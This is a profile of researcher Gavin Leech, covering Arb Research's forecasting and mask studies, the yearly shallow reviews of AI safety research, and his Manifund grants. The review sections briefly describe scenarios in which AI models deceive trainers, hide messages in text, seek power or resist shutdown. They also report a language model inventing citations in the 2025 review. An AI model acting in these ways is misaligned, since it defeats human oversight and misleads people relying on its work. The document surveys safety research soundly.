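# Gavin Leech: Arb Research, the annual reviews of AI safety research, and grants through Manifund

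## Gavin Leech, Arb Research and its studies of evidence and forecasts

Gavin Leech is a researcher and forecaster who co-founded Arb Research, a small consultancy that answers empirical questions for foundations, charities and think tanks. He also started a yearly review of AI safety research, funds projects in that field, and writes papers on how language models work and how people test them.

Leech built statistical models for the insurer AXA for three years before taking a PhD in artificial intelligence at the University of Bristol between 2020 and 2024, though a short Foresight Institute biography, *Gavin Leech*, gives the "actual topics" as epidemiology, metascience (the study of how research goes right or wrong) and machine learning. In 2024 and 2025 he was head of research at the Dwarkesh Podcast, on which Dwarkesh Patel interviews scientists, historians and people who build AI at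 length. Leech prepared material on guests, managed five editors, and led the writing of *The Scaling Era* (2025), an oral history of recent AI drawn from the interviews. "Scaling" means training ever larger models with more data and computing power, the method behind most of the progress of those years.

Much of Leech's work is in technical AI safety, which is research on how to build, test and monitor AI systems so that they do what people intend without causing serious harm. The field does not include work on laws and policy. Much of its informal discussion takes place on LessWrong, a public forum for essays on reasoning and AI. Much of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Custom grant portfolios*, Coefficient Giving says it has helped direct over $4 billion to all causes since 2012. Manifund, a much smaller operation, is a website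 where projects raise money from donors and where selected people, including Leech, receive a budget to give away on their own judgement.

### What Arb sells

Misha Yagudin and Leech founded Arb in 2021, according to the entry *Arb* on the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and calculation, where money and careers do the most good. Arb does original research, evidence reviews and large-scale data collection, mostly on forecasting, AI and pandemics. It also advertises "jaundiced literature reviews", presumably meaning reviews that are sceptical of published findings. In its first six months it worked on vaccine strategy, economics and grantmaking as well as AI risk. Leech names Schmidt Futures, Open Philanthropy and the Institute for Progress as clients, and lists some of the questions that they and others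 paid Arb to study: where best to run a clinical trial of a vaccine, how elite education helps students, and how tests of AI systems are misleading.

Arb's clients buy an answer, usually because they have a decision to make, so the work differs from academic research. An academic chooses a question partly because other academics will find the answer new, can spend years on it, and then has to get it past referees. A consultant takes the question as given, has weeks, and owes the client a best estimate even where the data are poor. An advocate starts with the conclusion. A consultancy is not supposed to, though its clients may well hope for a particular answer, and Arb works in a small community. Open Philanthropy, a client, also gave Arb $25,000 to hire more staff, and described it as serving nonprofits "largely within the effective altruism community". Leech received an early-career award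 from the same funder in 2022, and lists it among his conflicts of interest on his forum profile.

Yagudin has a strong record in forecasting. The EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting* lists him, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland as the main founders of Samotsvety, a group that puts probabilities on questions such as the risk of nuclear war, on which it published estimates in March 2022. That September, the group posted forecasts on AI and remarked that almost all its forecasters seemed to give at least a 5% chance to power-seeking AI disempowering humanity by 2070. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports that in the 2021 season of the forecasting tournament INFER, the team had a relative score of −3.259, where lower is better, and the next team had −0.889. It also reports that Yagudin had a Brier score of 0.185 on the public site Good Judgment Open, against a median of 0.275. The Brier score is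 the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, so a perfect forecaster would score zero.

Leech describes his own forecasting as "above superforecaster level". The term "superforecaster" comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments, where it meant the small group of participants with the best results. Leech gives no score to support the claim, and Samotsvety's published list of members and results does not include him, so the claim remains unverified.

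### Scoring old predictions

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. A common reply, which he credits to the economist Tyler Cowen, is to ask how well past thinkers predicted the future, without picking only those who became famous for being right. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on the study Karnofsky commissioned from Arb to find out. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, because people remember them for their stories. He had Arb look only at what they had said about the real future in essays, books and interviews, not at their fiction.

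Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. It searched the text for wording typical of predictions, checked the results by hand, and discarded anything unrelated to technology. Scorers, some of them contractors, then recorded each prediction's time horizon in years, whether it had turned out right, wrong or unclear, and whether it concerned technology alone or technology's effects on the economy or culture. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known at the time) through 3 (speculative but on trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The work took about eight weeks.

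Karnofsky's hit rate is the number right divided by the number right plus the number wrong, for predictions made at least thirty years ahead. It excludes predictions marked "unclear", which include both ambiguous cases and near misses. The last column of the table counts all the unclear predictions as wrong, which gives a lower bound on the hit rate.

| Writer | Right / wrong / unclear | Hit rate | Hit rate, difficulty 4 or 5 only | Floor, all predictions |
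|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 48% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 58% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 6% | 28% |

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a telephone to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground traffic to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein's successes were often safe bets, such as the absence of time travel, and only one of his seventeen difficult predictions that have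 resolved came true.

The main problem is vague predictions. Most had no date, so Arb generally assumed the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Arb offered readers $5 for every spreadsheet cell they got it to change, and some cells did change. Heinlein's forecast that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft had counted as correct until a reader pointed out that no such system exists. Dan Luu, a programmer and essayist, objected more broadly. He held, against both Karnofsky and Arb, that the record of futurists is "overall quite bad", as Linch (2022) summarised it in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*. Luu counts near misses as misses, and objects that Arb marked as right some statements that could hardly have been wrong, such as that something "may well" happen. On this view, a loosely correct prediction from 1964 is weak evidence of how far to trust a precise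 forecast today. Luu seems right about precision, but the floor in the table already counts near misses as misses, and it still puts Asimov and Clarke well above the professional futurists he graded, the best of whom managed about 10%.

Selection effects are harder to quantify. Karnofsky did not choose writers for their good records, but a writer whose predictions soon looked silly may have had less chance of becoming one of the Big Three. The third of their non-fiction that Arb could get in digital form may not resemble the rest. The scorers also judged difficulty decades later, knowing how things had turned out. Under the strictest filter (technology only, difficult, with a definite date), Asimov's success rate rises to 83%, but that is only five out of six predictions.

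Karnofsky did not ask Arb to record how confident the writers were, so the study cannot show whether they knew which of their ideas to trust. It does count against the claim that nobody can say anything true and non-obvious about the world thirty years out. Karnofsky also argued from it that forecasts about AI should do at least as well, since they take far more effort than these casual remarks did, and that even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be enough to take his thesis seriously. The gap between Clarke and Heinlein is a problem for that argument, because both wrote about rockets and the future for a living, and a reader in 1960 would have struggled to say which of them to believe.

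### Masks, mandates and failed replications

Leech brings the same distrust of accepted results to his academic work. In 2021 he published a collection of known psychology findings that did not reappear when other researchers repeated the experiments. The Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science commended him in 2023 for work on this problem. During the pandemic he worked on Covid models, and his best-known first-author paper from that work is about masks.

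Earlier studies of masks and Covid had reached conflicting results. In *Mask wearing in community settings reduces SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (2022), Leech, Rogers-Smith and colleagues suspected that many of these studies had measured the wrong thing. They had used the date of a mask mandate as a stand-in for mask wearing, but the two are only loosely connected. In South Korea, 94% of people already wore masks when the mandate began. In the Netherlands and Switzerland, where the mandates covered only public transport, few people reported wearing masks most of the time even three weeks later. Averaged over the regions with a new national mandate, mask wearing rose by only 8.6%, and most of that increase came before the mandate.

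So the team used data on mask wearing itself, from about 20 million responses to a survey that the University of Maryland ran through Facebook. The survey asked whether people had worn a mask most or all of the time in public over the past week, and the responses covered 92 regions on six continents from May to September 2020. In the team's model, each region starts with its own reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. R then changes with mask wearing, other government measures and people's movements, and a weekly random drift stands in for unmeasured causes. R determines daily infections, which become confirmed cases after a delay. The team estimated the effect of masks, assumed to be the same in every region, that best accounts for the case counts.

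The team estimated that R would fall by 25% if everyone reported wearing masks rather than no one, with a 95% interval from 6% to 43%. If R were 1.2 without masks, a 25% cut would bring it to 0.9 and the epidemic would shrink, but a 6% cut would leave it at 1.13 and the epidemic would keep growing. At the levels of mask-wearing people actually reached, the estimated cut was 19% in the average region. When the team modelled mandates instead of wearing, they found no effect on R. They interpret this as a sign that mandates are too coarse a signal to detect, and say it does not show that mandates are useless.

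This is an observational study, and people who put on masks may have become careful in other ways at the same time. Leech and colleagues ran 60 checks, changing assumptions and removing variables, and 95% of the median estimates fell between 22.7% and 31.3%. To test whether the result came merely from mask-wearing rising over a summer in which transmission fell, they also made a fake wearing variable for each region, a straight line from the true starting level to the true final level. The fake variable had an estimated effect of 7.6%, much smaller than the real one, but its interval ran from −20% to 30%, which includes the real estimate, so the check is reassuring but not conclusive. The paper's opening claim to "resolve" the conflicting results is too strong for an interval this wide, although its explanation of why studies of mandates disagree is convincing.

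### Counting new researchers

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams with a mentor, for projects lasting a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb to assess its impact, and Holton and Yagudin published the result in January 2024. They decided that the camp's main product was new researchers, meaning people who would not have joined the field without it. Nobody can directly observe who would have joined anyway, so they used two approaches to assess this.

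Holton and Yagudin first followed up 101 participants from three of the camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it, not counting the camp project and its sequels. Eight of the 21, or 7.9% of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields. Holton and Yagudin also surveyed all 249 people who had ever attended. Only 24 replied, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start. If none of those who didn't reply owed their start to the camp, the rate is 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin settled on an estimate of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

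With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget between $60,000 and $300,000, the camp would spend $6,000 per new researcher on the most favourable assumptions and $60,000 on the least. The summary gives only the two middle cases, $12,000 and $30,000. Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the same community, paid about $53,000 a year for each person it supported while they learned the skills of the field. The camp would be cheaper in three of the four cases and more expensive in the fourth, although the comparison favours the fund because it assumes that every one of its grants produces a researcher who would otherwise have been lost.

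The eight people are the weak point of the assessment, because they were interested in AI safety before they applied and some would probably have entered the field another way. Rejected applicants would have made a natural comparison, since their later publications would give some idea of what happens without the camp. The assessment also assumes that more AI safety research is good and does not try to judge its quality, as Holton and Yagudin admit.

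Arb's report opens by disclosing that Yagudin and Leech are alumni of the camp with friends in its community, that Sam Holton investigated independently, and that both directors and the camp's current organisers could comment on the text before publication. The disclosure does not mention that Leech vetted and interviewed applicants for the camp from 2018 to 2022. Leech also answered the survey, and Holton and Yagudin name him as typical of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, a group they number at four in one passage and five in another. One answer matters in so small a survey, but the estimate of 5 to 10% is based mainly on the publication records of the 101, which don't depend on his opinion of the camp.

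## The yearly review of AI safety research and what it counts as an agenda

Leech's yearly review lists what AI safety researchers work on. He calls it a shallow review because the people who compile it are not specialists in most of its subjects and spend only an hour or two on each entry.

Leech and a collaborator who writes as Stag opened the first edition, in 2023, by arguing that nobody can improve how a field allocates money and careers without knowing how it allocates them now. They wrote that most existing maps of AI safety research were too old to help, and that people had little common knowledge of who was doing what and why, or of which projects had ended or been renamed. Leech wrote that the live research agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he had entered the field.

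So he and Stag made an index, too long to read through and meant for searching. Someone who had heard an exciting idea at a conference could look up what became of it and roughly how many people were working on it. Leech and Stag did not rank the projects, and directing donations was not their main aim.

A reader on LessWrong described what a deep review would look like. Its writers would pick one view of the AI safety problem and work out which assumptions each agenda depends on and where it conflicts with the others. That would help researchers tell real disagreements from differences in vocabulary. But the writers would have to understand every agenda deeply, they would end up giving some more space than others, and the result would be too opinionated to be *the* survey of the field. Another commenter replied that the two kinds of review serve different purposes, so having one shouldn't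 stop anyone from writing the other. That seems right, but it weakens the argument from allocation, because a funder needs to know both where people are working and whether the work is any good, and a shallow review helps only with the first. Another commenter objected that the length of the list makes people overestimate how much progress the field has made. Leech and his co-authors continued the reviews, but warned readers that "activity is not the same as progress".

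### What counts as an agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists research agendas, which it defines as abstractions that span several papers and organisations. An agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". It can involve many groups, each of which can work on many agendas.

The compilers give Anthropic's work on circuits as their example of a coherent agenda. A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a neural network that together carry out an identifiable computation, and researchers trace circuits to find out how a model arrives at its answers. The work meets every part of the definition because it has a common method, a common aim and a recognisable team under Chris Olah.

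Iterative alignment is at the other extreme. The compilers call it "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". AI companies train a model, look at its outputs, and train it further towards the outputs they prefer. The people who do this share a method, but they have no common leader and may not share an aim. In 2023 Leech and Stag had to write the theory of change themselves, and remarked that they had not seen any of the companies state it. The theory assumes, among other things, that dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that it is hard for a model to deceive people without practice. A year later the entry was labelled a "non-agenda".

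Iterative alignment therefore counts as an agenda only because one shared feature is enough. Including it is sensible, since a list without the field's largest body of work would mislead readers. But with so loose a criterion, agendas vary greatly in size, and readers can learn very little from the number of them, about 70 in 2025. In 2023, one entry covered a single person, while iterative alignment had an estimated 1,000 or so full-time equivalents. The estimate for iterative alignment was "1000+" in 2024 and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. The companies are unlikely to have halved these teams in a year, so the fall probably reflects how rough the estimates are.

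An agenda can also continue after the team that made it famous has dissolved. OpenAI's Superalignment team had set out to build an automated alignment researcher, and in 2024 the compilers put only the team's name in their "graveyard" of inactive work. A reader objected that the team had dissolved and its leaders had left. One compiler replied that other people, some of them at OpenAI, were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed.

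### How the compilers make an entry

The 2023 review included a project if Leech had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. Each entry had a one-sentence summary, a theory of change, some names, an estimate of full-time-equivalent staff, the year's outputs, published critiques, funders and the amount of funding. Each also had a row for five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, such as whether a group can keep secrets and has trustworthy leadership. Leech left these unscored to remind readers how little people in the field know about one another. The compilers dropped the row from the next edition, writing that they had made their point.

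For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), they added their own guesses about what each agenda is for. The "target case", which they took from the researcher Richard Ngo, is the level of difficulty an agenda is meant to deal with:

- In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is a faithful record of how it reached its answer, and deception is hard for it.
- In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive their trainers and hide messages in ordinary text.
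- The pessimistic case is anything in between.

An agenda's "broad approach" is the kind of work it involves. Engineering means adjusting a model's outputs, behavioural work means studying how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive work means trying to understand the algorithms inside the model. The compilers added maths and philosophy, which provide concepts for the other three.

They also matched agendas to a list of "orthodox" alignment problems by a researcher known as davidad. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, assigns 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, but only six to the problem that a system with a goal has reason to resist shutdown. These counts depend on the compilers' guesses. In 2024, the compilers accepted three corrections from the researcher behind the "Altair agent foundations"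 entry. He changed its target case from worst to pessimistic, rejected the orthodox problem they had chosen, and replaced their estimate of 1 to 10 FTEs with 2.

The compilers searched more widely each year. In 2024 they scraped every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and reviewed the top 100, along with papers from conferences and the preprint server arXiv. They decided what to include based on "vibes". They spent about an hour on each entry that year and about two hours in 2025.

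By 2025 Arb Research had a more standardized process. Software gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts under "AI", and links from several people's newsletters and lists. A language model then removed what looked irrelevant and assigned the rest to agendas. The model systematically left out relevant work, so the team loosened the filter, went through everything that remained by hand, and reclassified it. They divided the agendas among themselves, asked ten friends in the field to review a draft of about 80 pages, and then asked 50 researchers to quickly check their own areas.

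The post and the website's *Methodology* page both contain conflicting totals for this search. In one passage of each, the totals are over 2,000 links collected and about 700 kept. In other passages, they are over 3,000 collected and about 800 in the review. The larger figures are probably the final ones, since the team's released data contain 3,300 candidate links. The smaller figures look like a count from earlier in the project that nobody updated.

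The 2023 edition had about 200 links and the 2024 edition about 300. The team says the count then jumped to 800 because they looked harder and the field had grown. They also estimate that the field grows around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to about 360. On those numbers, most of the increase comes from the harder search, so the link counts are a poor measure of how fast AI safety is growing.

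### New categories, and one entry over three years

The compilers rearranged the list as well. The table shows roughly where the 2023 categories ended up.

| 2023 category | Main successors in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Understand existing models | White-box safety; Evals |
| Control the thing | Black-box safety |
| Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it |
| Theory | Theory; Safety by construction; Multi-agent first |
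| Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Labs |

"Evals" test what a model can do and tends to do. Black-box work is about a model's behaviour, and white-box work is about its internals. "Make AI solve it" covers using AI systems to supervise or align other AI systems.

The old categories sorted research by purpose, but many techniques have more than one. In 2023, activation engineering, which means changing the numbers inside a model while it runs, appeared under both "understand" and "control". Sorting by purpose also failed in 2024, when the compilers noticed that much of the most interesting work had ended up in "miscellaneous". They wondered whether the problem was their categories or the idea of arranging research as a tree. Activation engineering now has its own entry under white-box safety, but a close relative called steering, which can also manipulate a model's internal representations,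 is under black-box safety, so the new categories overlap too.

Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training, has been on the list throughout. Timaeus is the best-known organisation working on it. The agenda's theory of change is that structures leave traces as they form, which researchers could use to catch deceptiveness and other dangerous traits early, because by the end of training it may be too late to intervene.

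In 2023 the entry had Timaeus in its title and listed ten full-time equivalent staff and $145,000 from Manifund. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated the staff at "10+?" and listed $700,050 in funding, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds now among the donors. The 2024 funding figure is almost five times the 2023 one, but it covers funding announced over two years. The 2024 entry also labelled the agenda pessimistic and cognitive, and listed four papers. By 2025 the entry was titled "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability" and listed 14 outputs but no funding figure.

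The title changed because the team decided to make agendas "less charisma-based" and more about the type of solution. The change helps newcomers see what kinds of research exist and makes groups that do similar work under another name easier to find, but grantmakers will find it harder to see how Timaeus itself has fared since 2023.

### Errors and omissions

Leech and Stag warned in 2023 that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims, and encouraged readers to object to them. Victor Levoso, a researcher whose entry listed $86,000 from the funder Lightspeed, replied that he had never received a grant from anyone. Another reader pointed out that a piece by Nate Soares, listed as a critique of one agenda, was a summary of it. The next edition, a year later, listed the same link as a critique of a related agenda, and the reader posted the same comment again.

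People can also drop out of the review. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and what that could mean for AI, was in the 2023 edition but missing from the 2024 one. He mentioned this in a comment, without complaint, and the compilers restored a section on his work. In 2025 his work had its own entry under "Safety by construction".

The most worrying errors came in 2025. AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected ideas in alignment, found that all three of its listed outputs had working links but titles that did not exist. One was the plausible "Learning Representations of Alignment". The entry also listed a nonexistent critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with an obvious placeholder for its web address. AE Studio's representative concluded that a language model had made these up and that they had slipped through review, and wondered how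 many other sections had the same problem.

The compilers don't appear to have replied to this complaint in the comments, and it is unclear whether they corrected the entry. When another reader asked how much of the post was AI-written, the compilers said they had written all of it themselves and pointed to their notes on where they had used language models. According to those notes, they used the models for one simple task at a time, including extracting titles and other details, and people closely reviewed the results. Errors in that extraction could explain wrong titles on correct links. A critique with a placeholder address is harder to explain, because anyone who clicked on it would have noticed.

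Most of the known errors are ones that somebody had a reason to look for. Researchers check their own entries, and those who read LessWrong leave comments. An academic who has never heard of the review will not report a mistake in it. A better test would be to check the titles and summaries of a hundred random links against the works themselves, but the compilers do not mention such a check when they describe their methods. Until someone does one, the links are more trustworthy than the text around them, and it is safer to open a paper before citing it from the list.

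The compilers use only public information, so they also miss unpublished research inside companies and drafts that circulate privately. They try to include early or hard-to-explain work, but admit that they mostly fail and end up with problems on which people can already write papers. They struggle to find academic work that uses different vocabulary, and they deliberately leave out policy, misuse and several other subjects. Arb Research cautions that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance, and that its coverage of critiques is probably "severely lacking".

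The 2025 team also stopped collecting public funding figures, which had been poor. In 2023 the full $5.3 million budget of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, appeared under two separate agendas, so anyone who added up the column would have counted it twice. The 2024 entries for large areas had only guesses such as "Tens of millions?". Dropping such numbers is better than printing them, but the original case for the review was that people need to know how resources are currently allocated. The review now has only estimates of full-time equivalents, in wide bands such as 10 to 50 for research on removing dangerous knowledge from models.

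### Authors, money and the 2026 edition

Leech has had a lot of help with the reviews, though people associate them with him. He and Stag made the 2023 edition. The 2024 edition lists technicalities (Leech's forum name), Stag, Stephen McAleese, jordinne and David Mathers as authors. Tomáš Gavenčiak, a researcher at Charles University in Prague and a project lead at Arb, "led and built" the 2025 edition, according to Manifund's *The AI safety stack*. Ozzie Gooen and his organisation QURI made its website.

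Nobody paid for the first edition, though Leech tried to get money for it afterwards. For the next one, Leech (2024) offered donors on Manifund three versions. For $8,000, they would get 80 hours of work that reused the old categories and relied on commenters for corrections. For $13,000, he would check more details and write more analysis, and for $17,000 he would add academic work and a polished report for policy people. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, funded what he called the "MVP version" (minimum viable product), evidently the $8,000 one. Nanda expected it to have more errors than a more expensive version, but thought that commenters would find most of them and that more money would not remove them all. The comments have since partly confirmed this, but the approach leaves the checking to whoever happens to read the post.

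A private donor then offered to make up the difference, and Leech asked people to stop sending money. Open Philanthropy planned to add $5,000, and another donor sent $10,000, partly for the 2025 edition. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, funded the work on that edition. Nanda and Coefficient Giving thus paid for a list that includes their own research or grantees, though this matters less because the compilers don't grade the work.

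As a regrantor, Leech had said that he wanted to fund things like his review "but better". He has since made a grant for a new edition. In a comment on Manifund, he wrote that he was "fully funding" it and that enough had happened during the year to justify one, including a return of theoretical work. He did not state the sum or name the year, but he mentioned experiments with an AI-made taxonomy "last year", which the team ran for the 2025 edition, so the grant must be for 2026. He probably made it in the second half of the year, since Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists no grant to a shallow review among those made up to June.

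The recipients are "Stephen and the crew", presumably McAleese and other past contributors. Leech said they had done most of the work on earlier editions. He disclosed that he had run those editions and said neither he nor Arb would take any of the money. Gavenčiak is building a catalogue of about 300 AI safety techniques, with Leech as an unpaid adviser, and expects it to supply data for the 2026 review.

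Leech granted that anyone could now have an AI put together a version of the list. But AI's taxonomy in the earlier experiments was "extremely lacklustre". He thought it worth trying again, but predicted that the crew would have to do much of the rethinking by hand. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so that result is weak evidence of what they would produce now. The last edition came out in mid-December 2025, and on the same schedule the next would be due within weeks.

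## Regranting and the projects Leech has funded

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to another person, the regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, pioneered the model and distributed about $100 million in six months. Manifund began its own programme in 2023 with about $2 million, of which $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor.

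Regrantors usually have other jobs, can approach people who haven't applied, and decide alone. Foundation staff, by contrast, make grants as their job, mostly from applications, and often have to persuade a committee first. Unlike private donors, regrantors can't withdraw the money for themselves and have to explain in public where it went.

A regrant usually starts with a conversation between the regrantor and the recipient, though people can also post proposals on Manifund's website and wait for offers. The regrantor chooses a sum and writes an explanation. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's mission. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but promises to "strongly defer" to the regrantor. Once staff approve it, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. Anyone can read the project description, both parties'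 names, the amount and the regrantor's reasons, so Manifund advises people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere.

### Arguments for and against regranting

Manifund's main selling point is speed. It says a grant can reach the recipient's bank account less than a week after being recommended. Its favourite example is Timaeus, the developmental interpretability group. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review of Manifund's grants, Manifund employee Richardson describes how four regrantors gave the group $143,200 in 2023, its first research funding. Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, said the money let them start months earlier. Personal knowledge also mattered, because the main funder, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland and knew more about him than a stranger would have learned from an application.

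Manifund tells donors who would rather trust full-time grantmakers that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. A professional who gives away millions has already funded the best projects they know of, while a newcomer can start with the best one or two in their own circle. This holds only if the professional has missed those projects and the newcomer can judge them about as well. It also counts against large budgets, since a regrantor's second $100,000 presumably goes to worse projects than the first. Manifund still hopes to give fifteen proven regrantors $200,000 each.

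Regrantors don't have much time to judge applicants. Manifund would like them to spend at least five hours a month on regranting, and in 2023 it did not pay them. Ozzie Gooen, who had worked with the Long-Term Future Fund, commented at the launch that he makes his best grants in a team, and suggested hiring someone full-time to investigate applicants for all the regrantors. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, leaned towards deciding quickly on grants under about $20,000, but agreed that a vote among several grantmakers made sense for grants above perhaps $100,000.

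Regrantors find it hard to avoid funding acquaintances, because much of what they know that others don't is about people they have worked with. In 2023 an anonymous commenter raised the same worry about the budgets themselves, objecting that Manifund had given $50,000 to Rachel Weinberg, Chen's wife, who had no record as a grantmaker. Chen replied that he and Weinberg had budgets so that they could test their own website. Weinberg later became one of the four early funders of Timaeus.

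Regrantors may fund their own projects, though Manifund checks those grants more closely. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a publication that his organisation was starting. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, since a donor who trusts Hendrycks's own work can give to the center directly. Hendrycks disputed the criticism.

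Manifund also assesses its own record in its 2026 appeal for donations. It calculates that its stake in Timaeus has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has regranted in total. Timaeus had merged with an organisation called Resolution and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which Manifund treats like a rise in a startup's share price. The figure reflects how much another funder was willing to give, which is some evidence of quality but not a research result. Richardson also thought that Timaeus would probably have found its earlier follow-on funding without Manifund. The successes in the appeal all began with grants made in 2023 and 2024, so they are little evidence of how well Leech's later grants have done.

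### ALERT and the start of his budget

Manifund named Leech among its first ten regrantors for 2025. More than a year earlier, he had given $5,000 through the site to a project called ALERT. In June 2025 his profile showed $89,500 remaining and $10,500 in recent grants, a total of $100,000, so the ALERT gift was not part of his 2025 budget. It was probably his own money, and 2025 is the safest date for the start of his role as a regrantor.

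Leech and the researcher Jan Kulveit came up with the idea for ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team. Sentinel, which grew out of it, describes the original plan as more prestigious and more expensive, and says that it "failed to coalesce". The forecaster Nuño Sempere then proposed a cheap version, with one team to watch for approaching catastrophes and a reserve of capable people to act when one came. Leech wrote that he had personally verified the demand for such a service. He credited Sempere with honesty and clarity, but described him as "lacking some others" among the qualities the project needed.

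In his progress report on Manifund, Sempere wrote that the forecasting team was "going great", but that he felt much better about detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than about doing anything about it. When Iran attacked Israel, the forecasters had warning a week before and again a day before. The response team met and learned how to assemble faster, but took no action. Sentinel later judged its way of running the reserve "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable" and proposed an alert system for a much larger pool of volunteers. Leech's $5,000 helped start a forecasting service that works, but the emergency response that gave ALERT its name has been weaker.

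### The regrants

The table combines Manifund's record of regrants up to June 2026 with the grant for the next shallow review, which Leech announced later.

| Date | Recipient or project | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Peli Grietzer | $10,000 | Virtue ethics as a basis for training AI |
| May 2025 | Orexin pilot | $500 | An experiment on reducing the need for sleep |
| June 2025 | Apart Research | $4,500 | Bringing new people into AI safety research |
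| August 2025 | Petr Salaba | $97,480 | Developing a feature film on gradual disempowerment |
| December 2025 | PIBBSS | $25,000 | Support for speculative basic research on alignment |
| December 2025 | The Metascience Observatory | $10,000 | Research on how science works |
| May 2026 | History of ideas concerning the future | about $13,000 | Historical research |
| May 2026 | Φ-Arena | about $7,000 | Interpretability of several AI models that act against one another |
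| Probably second half of 2026 | Shallow review | Not stated | A new edition |

The grants with known amounts come to about $167,500, and 58% of that went to the film. On his profile, Leech says he is most interested in technical alignment, control (keeping an AI system safe even if it is misaligned) and security. Only Grietzer's project and Φ-Arena are clearly technical work of this kind, and they received about 10% of the money. Adding PIBBSS and Apart, which support researchers in the field, raises the share to 28%. He also lists "macrostrategy and coordination" as an interest, which covers the shallow review and perhaps the history of ideas. A film for cinemas is hard to fit under any of these interests.

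Both the size of his grants and the length of his explanations vary. For the orexin pilot, named after a brain chemical that keeps people awake, he wrote only "strong team with nose in the game". For Apart, he went through a checklist. He judged its leaders technically competent and friendly, and noted that it tested its ideas by submitting them to conferences and handled many people, but he was unsure how much support it had from established researchers.

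### A philosopher's grant

Leech's fullest write-up is for one of his smaller grants, for Grietzer's *Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics*. The project starts from eudaimonia, the ancient Greek idea of active, rational flourishing. An ordinary planner picks whatever means will reach its goal. Grietzer is interested in agents that promote something in a way that is itself an instance of it, such as promoting peace peacefully or mathematics mathematically. He thinks developers may find it easier to give an AI a value like transparency if they treat that value as a practice of this sort. A model that promoted transparency transparently would not lie to make the world more open later. Grietzer planned to spend three to four months developing the theory, starting to test it, and turning it into guidelines for post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour.

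Leech called this an attempt to "invent virtue post-training". He did not know whether current models could learn such stable loops, but was glad that someone was trying. He reported that the usual funders had turned the project down, and guessed that this was because theory was out of fashion, virtue ethics is usually impossible to turn into something measurable, Grietzer was not good at selling his work, or the funders did not know his record. Leech knew it from working with him on two technical papers, and rated his experimental skill at the level of a decent PhD student in machine learning. Regranting is meant to use this kind of private knowledge. But the funders may also have rejected the project because it was weak, and Leech came close to conceding that with his point about virtue ethics.

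He was concerned that the proposal contained almost no machine learning, that Grietzer seemed to have had trouble finding collaborators, and that few people in AI safety might follow the argument even if the data were good. Grietzer publicly corrected the point about collaborators, saying that two volunteers, Kenny Easwaran and Tan Zhi-Xuan, were already advising him on decision theory and that he had not yet tried to recruit engineers.

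Leech rated the cost-effectiveness "very high" at $40,000 per FTE, which is $10,000 for three months, annualized. That figure shows that Grietzer's work is cheap to fund, but it doesn't account for the value of the research if it succeeded. It also assumes the smallest version of the project. Grietzer received a second $10,000 and withdrew $20,000 in all, so the cost for the planned period would be up to twice as high, although some of the extra money was meant for computing.

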